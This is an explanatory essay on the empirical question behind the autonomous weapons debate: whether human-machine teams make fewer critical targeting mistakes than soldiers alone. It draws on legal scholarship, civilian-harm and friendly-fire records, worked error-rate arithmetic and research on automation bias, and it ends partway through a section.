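# Do human-machine teams make fewer critical mistakes than humans alone? The empirical question behind the autonomous weapons debate

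## The question and its place in the autonomous weapons debate

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban such weapons, restrict them or allow their development. Much of the argument rests on the factual claim that machines, or people working with machines, make fewer grave errors in war than people alone. These errors are attacks on civilians or friendly troops, and failures to stop a real threat before it kills. If the claim is true, a ban could lead to deaths that the weapons would have prevented, but if it is false, the weapons will increase the number of deaths.

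Autonomous weapons predate the debate about them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US rules on autonomy, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous systems since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming in. Newer weapons can fly to an area and use image-recognition software to search it for targets such as Russian tanks. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a new US command for autonomous warfare, which the defense secretary had proposed two months earlier.

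### One decision, three arrangements

In 2012, Human Rights Watch, which supports a ban on autonomous weapons, described a case in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop, and the soldier has to decide whether this is an attack. Kevin Jon Heller examines the example at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

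A soldier who decides using only the equipment soldiers ordinarily carry is the *human alone*. If the soldier's sight has software that outlines each figure and labels the object in its hands "rifle" or "toy", the soldier still pulls the trigger, but the label influences the decision, so this is a *human-machine team*. A soldier and a sentry gun that will fire in five seconds unless the soldier presses a stop button are also a team, though the machine has a much larger role. If the gun has no stop button, or fires faster than any human can react, the arrangement becomes the *machine alone*, because the software classifies the children as armed or unarmed and the gun acts on whatever it outputs.

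Military writers describe the same range by a person's place in "the loop". A person is in the loop when the system cannot attack until that person approves, on the loop when the system attacks by itself but a supervisor can stop it, and out of the loop when nobody can intervene after activation. A person in or on the loop is part of a human-machine team. An autonomous weapon may or may not have such a person, because the US definition, which Heller quotes, includes weapons that an operator can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that supervised and unsupervised systems are routinely confused. This confusion is serious for anyone counting errors, because a weapon's good record under supervision is no evidence of how it would perform unsupervised.

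A person in the loop may also have little influence. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite press reporting on Project Maven, a US targeging program, in which operators might sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and gives an example in which intervening is dangerous. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably and manual correction makes crashes more likely. A catapult launch is a narrow, repeatable task with no enemy interfering, so the example shows only that human control is not always safer.

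The human side of the comparison also needs defining, because nobody in a modern force makes decisions without technical aids. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and computer. According to Heller, Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but operators disregarded the information. This could be classed as a human error or as an error by the human-machine team. The workable convention is to let "human alone" mean a person or crew with the equipment in ordinary use, minus the particular advice or automation under test. This baseline changes as ordinary equipment changes. It already includes missiles that home in on radar transmitters. Horowitz told Schneider that no person controls these missiles after launch, even if the transmitter turns out to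 be on the roof of a school.

### The argument from fewer errors

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is the usual standard for judging these decisions. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Shooting the children with the toy guns would be a failure of distinction. Proportionality would apply if they were real gunmen firing from a crowd.

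The argument for machines starts from the moral premise that we should judge a weapon by the harm it does compared with the harm the alternative would do. Its empirical premise is that machines, or human-machine teams, will make fewer mistakes than soldiers. It follows that militaries may use them. Heller goes further and concludes that militaries would have to use them, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions demands "constant care" to spare civilians, and a state that could reduce civilian deaths by sending a machine would breach that duty by sending soldiers. Some prominent critics accept that better performance would count in favor of using machines. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that there could be an obligation to use robots if they complied with the law better than people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow,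 who holds that such weapons are wrong in themselves, grants that fewer noncombatant deaths would make a strong case for deploying them.

The moral premise concerns total harm, but the evidence for the empirical premise is usually an error rate per decision. An army that halves the share of its attacks that are mistaken but launches three times as many attacks makes 50% more mistakes than before.

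Heller's case rests more on the failings of soldiers than on the strengths of machines. He reviews research on cognitive bias, fatigue, stress and fear, and argues that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly under fire. He cites a 1993 experiment in which Perrin, Barnett and Walrath had naval officers judge the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. The officers gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusion and neglected the reliability of their sources, and experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. The experiment is good evidence that trained people reason badly in a realistic setting, but it does not show how often a crew fires on the wrong aircraft.

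He is more careful about the toy guns than his conclusion might suggest. If the guns look like toys, he says, the task is object recognition, and he cites a commercial detector that recognizes certain weapon types with nearly 95% certainty. If they look real and the mother shouts nothing that makes the situation clear, he concedes that a human soldier would be better at seeing that the children are playing. But he adds that the soldier could be a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and is terrified of dying, and that being able to judge well is different from actually doing so. He also admits that machines will struggle to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, though he doubts that people do it any better.

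Schwarz and Renic criticize the machine side of the comparison. They found that the 95% figure comes from a company's promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Such figures describe performance in limited settings, and an enemy who hides, uses camouflage or corrupts data will create situations unlike those the system was trained on. They reply that even if Heller's critics have idealized soldiers, he has idealized the weapons. They call the insistence that autonomous weapons will one day morally outperform humans "an article of faith".

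Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, made two objections that matter for measurement. The first is that comparing soldiers with robots misdescribes what armies are doing. Militaries mostly use AI in decision-support systems, which find or rank targets and leave the decision to a person, so human and machine errors become hard to separate. The second is that there are no adequate statistics on human targeting errors, so she questions what the machines are being compared with.

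In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller concedes that vendors' claims deserve suspicion and that nobody knows when machines will overtake soldiers. It may take decades in dense urban fighting, or never happen, but it may come soon in the air and at sea. His test is purely relative. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He calls his prediction falsifiable and says he will join the campaign for a ban if it proves wrong.

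He answers Bo's question about statistics by saying that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that extensive records exist of how accurately soldiers shoot. Marksmanship does affect civilian harm, as he says, but records of hits and misses don't show whether soldiers chose the right person to shoot at, so Bo's complaint still stands on that point.

### Objections that better error rates would not answer

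Some opposition to these weapons would end if the machines proved reliable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses but thinks the technology is too unreliable for now, according to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need*. Horowitz complained to Schneider that people often conflate such doubts with moral objections. Data on mistakes would not affect most of the moral objections.

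The best known objection to autonomous weapons concerns dignity, and no experiment could settle whether it is right. Heyns wrote that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill "even if it may be more accurate than humans", and that a person should make a new decision each time. Heller answers that the weapon makes no decision because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and that it is hard to tell potential victims that their dignity requires more of them to die. Schwarz and Renic doubt that setting the rules in advance, without knowing whom the weapon will hit, is morally the same as deciding in the moment to kill a particular person.

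The debate also concerns responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so when an autonomous weapon kills civilians through a malfunction, there may be no one to convict. Heller points out that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime either, and that courts can convict a commander without naming the subordinate who committed the crime. Bo thinks this accepts a bad situation too readily. She expects AI to spread control over so many programmers, data labellers and operators that responsibility may effectively vanish, or fall on whoever was nearest, as it has tended to fall on pilots in accidents involving automated aircraft. Fewer errors would mean fewer deaths for which nobody is held responsible, but would not make anyone responsible for those that remained.

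The worry that such weapons make war easier to start grows stronger as the machines make fewer errors. Democracies hesitate to fight partly because their soldiers will die. Their publics also dislike killing foreign civilians, as Johns and Davies found in survey experiments that Heller cites. A weapon that spares both groups removes both reasons to hesitate. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection, but notes that it applies equally to high-altitude bombing and to almost every other advance in precision over the past century.

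One objection to autonomous weapons can be read as an empirical claim or a legal one. Bo writes that distinction and proportionality require contextual judgment and not just the classification of objects. She may be predicting that machines will get the hard cases wrong, which tests could help confirm or refute. Or she may mean that the law requires a human judgment whatever its quality, in which case test results would be irrelevant. US policy is similarly ambiguous. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of the Department of Defense, but doesn't specify whether the judgment is there to prevent mistakes or for its own sake.

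### Two questions in one

Most of this dispute compares soldiers with machines, but militaries usually face two different choices. The first is whether to give a soldier or commander an automated aid, which depends on whether human-machine teams outperform humans alone. The second is whether to remove the person once the aid is working, which depends on whether machines alone outperform teams. Evidence that the aid helps people does not show that it would do better without them.

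In a 2023 article, Heller argues that soldiers judge badly and that people supervising autonomous weapons would too, because they trust machines too much or too little, or cannot become alert quickly enough at a critical moment. He expects excessive trust to become a bigger problem as machines become more reliable. He proposes replacing human control during an attack with "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful class of targets and confirm the weapon's competence beforehand, away from the pressure of battle.

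By 2025, in his reply to Bo, Heller treats the effect of decision-support systems as an open empirical question. He says he would welcome software that helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately, but that these systems might on balance make identification less accurate. He then offers a rule that we want people in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons, and out of it if we can. This rule works if either the soldier or the software is better across the board, but it leaves out the case in which they make different mistakes. For example, a soldier might recognize a children's game where the software detects two rifles, and the software might identify a toy that a frightened soldier would have fired on. A team might then do better than either alone, provided that each correction comes in time and the soldier can tell when to accept the software's.

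Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, described the work on error rates as mixed in an interview with WIRED in April 2024. Some mixed results are to be expected as long as people pool the question of whether a team beats the human alone with the question of whether it beats the machine alone. If software is more accurate than its user, it can improve the user's decisions even if the user sometimes overrides it and makes the result worse than the software's own. The same trial would then show the team doing better than the human alone but worse than the machine alone.

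## What counts as a critical mistake, and how often people make them unaided

A critical mistake is an error whose harm is grave and hard to reverse. Mistaking one model of enemy tank for another may harm nobody if both are lawful targets, but a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a gunman may kill the farmer. An ordinary accuracy score gives both errors the same weight.

Some civilian deaths follow from sound decisions. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. One of their categories covers civilians who entered the target area after the weapon had left the aircraft. A better decision-maker would not have prevented those deaths, so they are bad luck rather than mistakes. Other cases are harder to classify. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian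 Harm*, found that most deaths of civilians near a genuine target came from something the attackers had not anticipated, often unseen people inside a building. Such deaths count as mistakes if a careful attacker would have looked for longer.

A mistake, as the term is used here, requires that the attacker believed the target was lawful. This excludes deliberate crimes, such as the murder of Afghan children in 2012 by Robert Bales, an American sergeant who went on trial for it. By contrast, the US military has conducted thousands of non-criminal inquiries into civilian casualties, according to War on the Rocks. The legal line between mistake and crime is less clear, because several international courts have accepted recklessness as criminal intent. Hathaway and Khan conclude that a strike which a government calls a tragic mistake can also be a war crime. Such a strike still counts as an error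 here, since the attacker got the target wrong. Excluding murder leaves out one possible advantage of machines, which feel no desire for revenge.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to attack can be wrong in two ways.

| | Lawful target | Not a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Correct engagement | False engagement |
| Holds fire | Missed threat, if the target then causes harm | Correct restraint |

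Soldiers rarely know for certain whether the person they face is an attacker. Their orders, training and fear determine how confident they must be before they fire. Raising that threshold prevents some false engagements but lets some real attackers through.

Suppose a unit at a checkpoint meets 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 carry attackers. (Real checkpoints see a far smaller share, but round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.) The same soldiers might produce these results under a strict rule for opening fire and a loose one:

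| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped, of 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Missed threats | 30 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles fired on, of 900 | 10 | 25 |
| Total errors | 40 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 97% |

The loose rule is more accurate. But suppose that firing on a civilian vehicle kills four people on average, because families travel together, while a missed attacker kills one. The expected loss, meaning the average harm per decision, is then:

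expected loss = (probability of a false engagement × its harm) + (probability of a missed threat × its harm)

Under the strict rule this comes to 0.010 × 4 + 0.030 × 1 = 0.070 deaths per vehicle. Under the loose rule it is 0.025 × 4 + 0.005 × 1 = 0.105. Over 1,000 vehicles, 105 people die under the loose rule and 70 under the strict one, even though the loose rule is more accurate.

This ranking depends on the weights. If a false engagement did less than about 1.7 times the harm of a missed threat, the loose rule would be better. Experiments can estimate how often each error happens and how many people it kills, but they can't determine how a state should weigh a foreign civilian's life against the life of one of its own soldiers.

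The weights also imply how sure a soldier should be before firing. If a soldier thinks a target is real with probability p, firing carries an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of a false engagement, and holding fire carries p times the harm of a missed threat. If a false engagement has a harm of four and a missed threat has a harm of one, firing does less expected harm only when p is above 80%. The Obama administration required "near certainty" for some of its strikes. If that means 95%, the threshold is right only for someone who considers a false engagement 19 times as bad as a missed threat. *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy*, another War on the Rocks article, calls the standard almost impossibly high. It also argues that forbidding every strike that might kill a civilian would encourage fighters to surround themselves with civilians. If so, a stricter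 rule would change the situations soldiers face as well as how they respond.

People and machines can also differ in how much harm each error does. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines risk as the probability of a failure combined with its consequences, which grow the longer a person takes to step in. A soldier who misjudges one vehicle may realize the mistake after the first shots. A faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and others of the same type could fail in the same way at the same time. A machine with a lower error rate could therefore still do more harm on average.

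The trade-off between the two errors is unavoidable only while the decision-maker gets no better at telling targets apart. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan worked harder to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need bombs and artillery less. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper from a division of the US Joint Staff, found no apparent rise in friendly casualties or harm to the mission. This suggests that better information can reduce one error without increasing the other. However, the evidence is not independent, because the paper's author, Larry Lewis, works for CNA, the research organization that had advised the force on the changes.

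### Civilians mistaken for enemies

Lewis and his colleagues at CNA have also produced much of the evidence on how often soldiers misidentify civilians. They have analyzed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, mostly from American and allied operations. Lewis and Ilachinski write that in about half of the cases in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken the civilians for the enemy and aimed at them, though the US military had assumed that civilians were dying because they happened to be near valid targets. CNA (2018) likewise attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification.

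One of its examples is from Kunar province in May 2011. Soldiers at an observation post saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week. None of the four wore the headscarves that women traditionally wear there, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defense, which killed one girl and wounded four. They were 6 to 17 years old and were gathering grass for their animals. They had metal sickles for cutting the grass and were carrying it in their headscarves.

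Soldiers can also attack civilians because they attach accurate information about an enemy to the wrong person or place. Lewis and Ilachinski call this misassociation, and distinguish it from misperception, in which someone's appearance or behavior seems threatening. Software that could tell a sickle from a rifle might have helped in Kunar, but it wouldn't help a crew that had lost track of a suspect's car and was following a different one.

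The pattern of errors varies from war to war. In Iraq, civilian casualties came mainly from "escalation of force" incidents, in which troops at checkpoints or in convoys fired on vehicles that seemed threatening. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis counted more than 500 casualties from such incidents in the first half of 2005, eight times the highest figure for a similar period in Afghanistan. It cautions that traffic, roads and troop locations differed between the two countries.

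Hathaway and Khan cite a *New York Times* investigation, led by Khan, of the later air war against the Islamic State. The military's own assessments found misidentification in only 4% of the cases in which it accepted that civilians had probably been harmed. When reporters visited strike sites, they judged misidentification a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

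The gap between half in Afghanistan and 4% in Iraq and Syria may partly reflect a real difference. Troops on the ground in Afghanistan often fired at people who seemed about to attack them, whereas much of the later campaign was air strikes on buildings. But the methods of investigation also differed. Assessors who rely on video from the air may never learn that the men at a gate were a family, and the higher figure of 17% from site visits suggests that this happened often. However, the reporters visited only a fraction of the sites, so their figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole campaign.

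### Friendly fire

Estimates of friendly fire also vary widely, even though armies keep better records of their own dead than of foreign civilians. Military writers long put it at about 2% of casualties, a figure usually credited to Shrader's *Amicicide* (1982). Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide* reviewed medical studies of casualties from most twentieth-century conflicts and found a consistent 10–15%. A Canadian study attributed between 7% and 21% of Allied casualties in a single 1945 operation to friendly artillery alone, according to the Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025).

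In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle, or 24%, according to Stars and Stripes (2003). CNA attributes 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17%, to friendly fire. The defense website StrategyPage (2010) counts 30 US Army deaths from friendly fire in 55 incidents from September 2001 to 2010, about 1% of the Army's combat deaths.

These percentages are a poor measure of how often soldiers choose the wrong target, because the denominator is the number of friendly casualties. If an army loses few people to the enemy, friendly fire will account for a high share of its casualties even if it rarely makes mistakes. In the Gulf War, US forces killed or wounded 107 of their own and, by a conservative estimate, 20,000 of the enemy. By that estimate, friendly fire made up about 0.5% of the casualties they caused.

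Some friendly fire has causes other than mistaken identity. In the 1945 operation, poor radio links between infantry and artillery contributed to the losses, so some gunners may not have known where their own troops were. CNA cites both misidentification and poor awareness of the situation as frequent causes in 2003, but doesn't give a share for either. Its examples include a Patriot missile battery shooting down a Navy jet. Automation played a part in that incident, so CNA's record isn't limited to mistakes people made unaided.

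At Nasiriyah in March 2003, a company of Marines under heavy fire called for air support without knowing that another company had already crossed the bridge ahead. The attack pilots were told that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. They attacked there at least eight times, and American fire killed at least 10 Marines. The pilots' decision was reasonable given what they had been told. The critical mistake was in the information they received, and a test of how well pilots recognize vehicles would not have detected it.

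### Expectation, pressure and fatigue

Many of these errors began with an expectation. Near Basra in 2003, two American pilots saw orange markings on a convoy and wondered whether they were the panels that allied vehicles carried to prevent friendly fire. A controller assured them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

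Expectations can also make contrary evidence seem irrelevant. In September 2015 a US air strike hit two homes in Mosul and killed four civilians. Hathaway and Khan describe how the targeting team took men opening a gate for visitors as a sign of controlled access to an Islamic State headquarters. The team saw no weapons, but did not count this against its theory because it reasoned that the group usually kept its weapons hidden.

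In another strike, north of Raqqa, a task force looking for an explosives factory saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate, which can be used in bombs. It hit a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like a second explosion. This seemed to confirm that the site was an explosives factory, so the task force also struck three buildings. The later assessment found no second explosion and concluded that the site was probably a cotton gin. Mahshie (2021), in *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, reports that confirmation bias was also blamed for a drone strike in Kabul three days after an attack killed 13 Americans.

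These cases show how expectation leads people to make mistakes, but not how much it raises the error rate, because investigators choose cases where the decision turned out badly. Soldiers who have come under attack every day for a week have good reason to expect another attack, and the same expectation may have led other units to fire correctly. Measuring its effect would require a sample of good decisions as well as bad ones.

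The evidence on pressure is also indirect. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that misidentification often occurred when troops fired in self-defense at people whose behavior seemed hostile. Lewis and Ilachinski add that troops in Iraq tended to fire on apparent threats at distances far greater than self-defense required, and that some air strikes in Afghanistan continued after the danger to the troops had passed. Fear could explain all of this by making troops quicker to fire, but so could training or loose rules. CNA attributes much of the improvement after 2009 to moving decisions away from moments of immediate pressure. Guidance, training and surveillance changed in the same period, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of reduced pressure.

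More time does not always prevent mistakes. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The crew thought the vehicles were about to attack American troops, although they changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 km from the troops. Specialists studying the video reported that children were present, but they could not contact the troops directly, and the drone crew did not pass the report on. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people whose brightly colored clothing suggested they were women.

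CNA attributes none of the six incidents it describes in detail to fatigue, which Heller counts against soldiers. However, investigators would have missed fatigue if they did not ask how long people had been awake. These reviews therefore give no estimate of how much fatigue raises the risk of a false engagement.

### Why nobody can state an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires a count of errors and a count of decisions, and militaries have no reliable count of either. The United States had no reliable figures for civilian casualties in Afghanistan until 2009, the eighth year of the war. By January 2019 the Pentagon had acknowledged 1,190 civilian deaths from its air strikes in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while Airwars, an organization that tracks civilian harm, counted at least 7,200, according to The Cipher Brief.

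The Pentagon's figure is lower partly because of how it investigated. In the assessments Khan obtained through a lawsuit, the military judged just over 200 allegations credible and about 1,100 not credible. Reporters on the ground found that some of the rejected allegations were true. Hathaway and Khan blame poor video, incomplete strike logs and letting units investigate themselves, among other failings. Lewis told PBS NewsHour that attackers often don't know who is inside a building before they strike it, or how the strike affected those people.

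Investigators also disagree about who was a civilian. After a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, US Central Command counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It left another 60 people unclassified, partly on the grounds that women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths for 2025 omits everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, as CBS News noted in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

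That total illustrates several of these problems. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, reported 153 civilians killed, all in three strikes in Yemen. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counted 208 deaths in the same campaign. According to Thairath (2026), the military visited none of the sites and interviewed no witnesses, and in February 2026 it was still assessing 15 other incidents. The deadliest of the three strikes killed 80 people at a fuel port that the US had meant to hit. That strike was arguably disproportionate, but the US did not misidentify the target, so even an agreed death toll would not measure false engagements.

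The records may get worse. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.

Counts of decisions are even scarcer. Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by all strikes. Small Wars Journal reports 26,227 US air strikes in Afghanistan from 2014 to 2021, but notes that others dispute the figure and that the public database omitted at least 456 strikes in 2016 alone. Analysts with access to classified records can do better. Lewis used such records to compare strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011. Drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, according to Common Dreams (2013).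 Humans controlled both kinds of strike, and the ratio does not give the underlying rate for either.

Even a complete list of strikes would cover only the decisions to fire. At the imaginary checkpoint, soldiers under the strict rule fired on 80 vehicles, 10 of them civilian, so 12.5% of their attacks were false engagements. But they met 900 civilian vehicles and fired on 1.1% of them. A machine could look better or worse than the soldiers depending on which figure its makers compared. Calculating the second figure for a real war would require a record of every civilian whom soldiers considered a possible threat and left alone.

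## How human and machine errors combine

How often soldiers using targeting software choose the wrong target depends partly on how they respond to its advice. They may catch the software's mistakes or follow them, and they may reject correct advice. An army therefore cannot calculate the combined error rate just from how often the soldiers and the software each choose the wrong target on their own.

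Consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a vehicle is a lawful target. The software gives an answer, and a person accepts or overrides it. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gives the right one, and overriding right advice always gives the wrong one. The team therefore errs at this rate:

team error = (machine error rate × chance the person accepts wrong advice) + (machine accuracy × chance the person overrides right advice)

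Suppose people alone are wrong in 10% of cases and the machine alone in 5%. Suppose also that people using the machine accept 60% of its wrong advice and override 3% of its right advice. The team's error rate is then 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0585, or 5.85%. The team does better than people alone, which researchers call augmentation. But it does worse than the machine alone, so it does not achieve synergy, which means doing better than both.

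In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 500 mistakes. The people catch 200 of them (40%) but also wrongly override 285 of the machine's 9,500 correct answers (3%), so the team makes 585 mistakes. Even a 3% override rate adds more mistakes than the people catch, because the machine is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. To make fewer mistakes than the machine alone, the people would have to override less than about 2.1% of its correct answers or catch more than 57% of its mistakes.

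The formula doesn't include the 10% error rate of people alone, which is the baseline for judging the team. That rate affects the team's error rate only indirectly, because people who judge a kind of case well are likely to be better at recognizing bad advice about it.

### Rare cases and shared blind spots

Now suppose that one case in 100 is unfamiliar, perhaps because the enemy has started using a kind of vehicle missing from the software's training data. Here people alone are wrong 25% of the time, and the machine alone is wrong 50% of the time. People accept 80% of its wrong advice and override 5% of its right advice. The team's error rate in these cases is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 42.5%.

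| | Human alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases (99%) | 10% | 5% | 5.85% |
| Unfamiliar cases (1%) | 25% | 50% | 42.5% |
| All cases | 10.15% | 5.45% | 6.22% |

Giving people the machine still cuts the overall error rate from about 10.2% to 6.2%, even though it makes them much worse at unfamiliar cases. In 10,000 decisions, the team makes about 411 fewer errors than people alone in familiar cases and about 17 more in unfamiliar ones. If an error in an unfamiliar case does more than about 23 times as much harm as one in a familiar case, the machine increases total harm despite improving accuracy. The difference in harm can be larger than that, for example between firing a missile at a full airliner and firing one at an empty truck.

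How well a team could perform also depends on whether the person and the machine fail in the same cases. In the familiar cases, if their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time. An ideal judge who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would therefore be wrong only 0.5% of the time. But if people also fail in every case the machine gets wrong, both are wrong 5% of the time, and even the ideal judge would do no better than the machine alone. When both are wrong in a yes-or-no decision, they give the same answer, so the machine's answer gives the person no reason to look again.

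Bad information can create such a blind spot even when the person and the software reason differently. The pilots at Nasiriyah in 2003 attacked American Marines after hearing that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. Software that took its map of friendly positions from the same headquarters would probably have confirmed the target.

People may accept a machine's wrong advice because they would have made the same mistake alone or because they trust the machine too much, and these causes need different remedies. In the unfamiliar cases, people working alone would be wrong in at most half of the machine's failures, even if all their mistakes fell there. They accept 80% of its wrong advice, so the advice itself must cause at least 30 percentage points of that. Better training in when to doubt the machine might reduce that part, but it would not help with the cases people misjudge on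 their own, which call for a different sensor or another source of information.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint might fire because the software labels a farmer's tool a rifle. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a soldier ignores a suspicious driver because no alarm has sounded.

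*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots in a simulator dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, though other cockpit instruments contradicted it. Of the pilots using the automated checklist, 75% shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Some pilots would evidently have chosen the wrong engine anyway, but the bad advice tripled the share who did.

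Psychologists disagree about what causes automation bias. One explanation is that people save effort by relying on the machine's output instead of searching for information themselves. Another is that they believe the machine knows better. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore distinguish people who never look at the contradicting evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. A display that showed the evidence prominently might help the first group but not the second. Earlier research they review found that the bias is stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. Experience doesn't reliably protect against the bias. A later study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Researchers have also measured automation bias in doctors and military cadets.

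However, a person can accept a machine's mistake without being biased. In the familiar cases above, someone who could not tell the machine's good advice from its bad advice would do best to accept all of it. That person would catch none of the machine's mistakes but would be wrong only 5% of the time, compared with 5.85% for the team.

People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been more accurate. This often starts after they have seen the machine fail, and it can cause many errors when the machine is good. In the example, each extra percentage point of wrongful overriding adds 0.95 points to the team's error rate, while each extra point of wrongful acceptance adds only 0.05. A training course that cut acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% would lower the error rate by one point. That benefit would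 disappear if the course also made people slightly more suspicious of right advice, raising wrongful overriding from 3% to just over 4%.

Warning people about AI errors can make them follow less bad advice, but they may still do worse with the AI than without it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue, with help from an AI that made systematic errors. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed less of its bad advice than people who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But in the third experiment, people with the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. Most people could do the task well unaided, so good advice could improve their results only slightly,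 while bad advice had many chances to mislead them. People may also keep making the AI's characteristic mistakes after it stops advising them, as they did in an earlier study by the same researchers.

### When the machine is usually right

A more reliable machine gives its supervisor less practice at catching failures and less reason to check. Suppose an upgrade cuts the machine's error rate from 5% to 4%, and its users, now more trusting, accept 90% of its wrong advice instead of 60%. The machine errors they accept rise from 3% to 3.6% of all decisions. If they still wrongly override 3% of the machine's correct advice, the team's total error rate rises from 5.85% to 6.48%. But greater trust should also make people override less correct advice. If they override only 1.5% of it, the team's error rate falls to 5.04%, lower than before the upgrade, although users now catch only a tenth of the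 machine's errors.

There is some evidence that people do check less. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had members of the public judge whether statements were true after showing them an AI's estimate of the probability. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it even odds, but this did little damage to their accuracy. Accuracy suffered more in a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, which the paper cites. There, a more precise AI reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, and people were more accurate with a less precise one.

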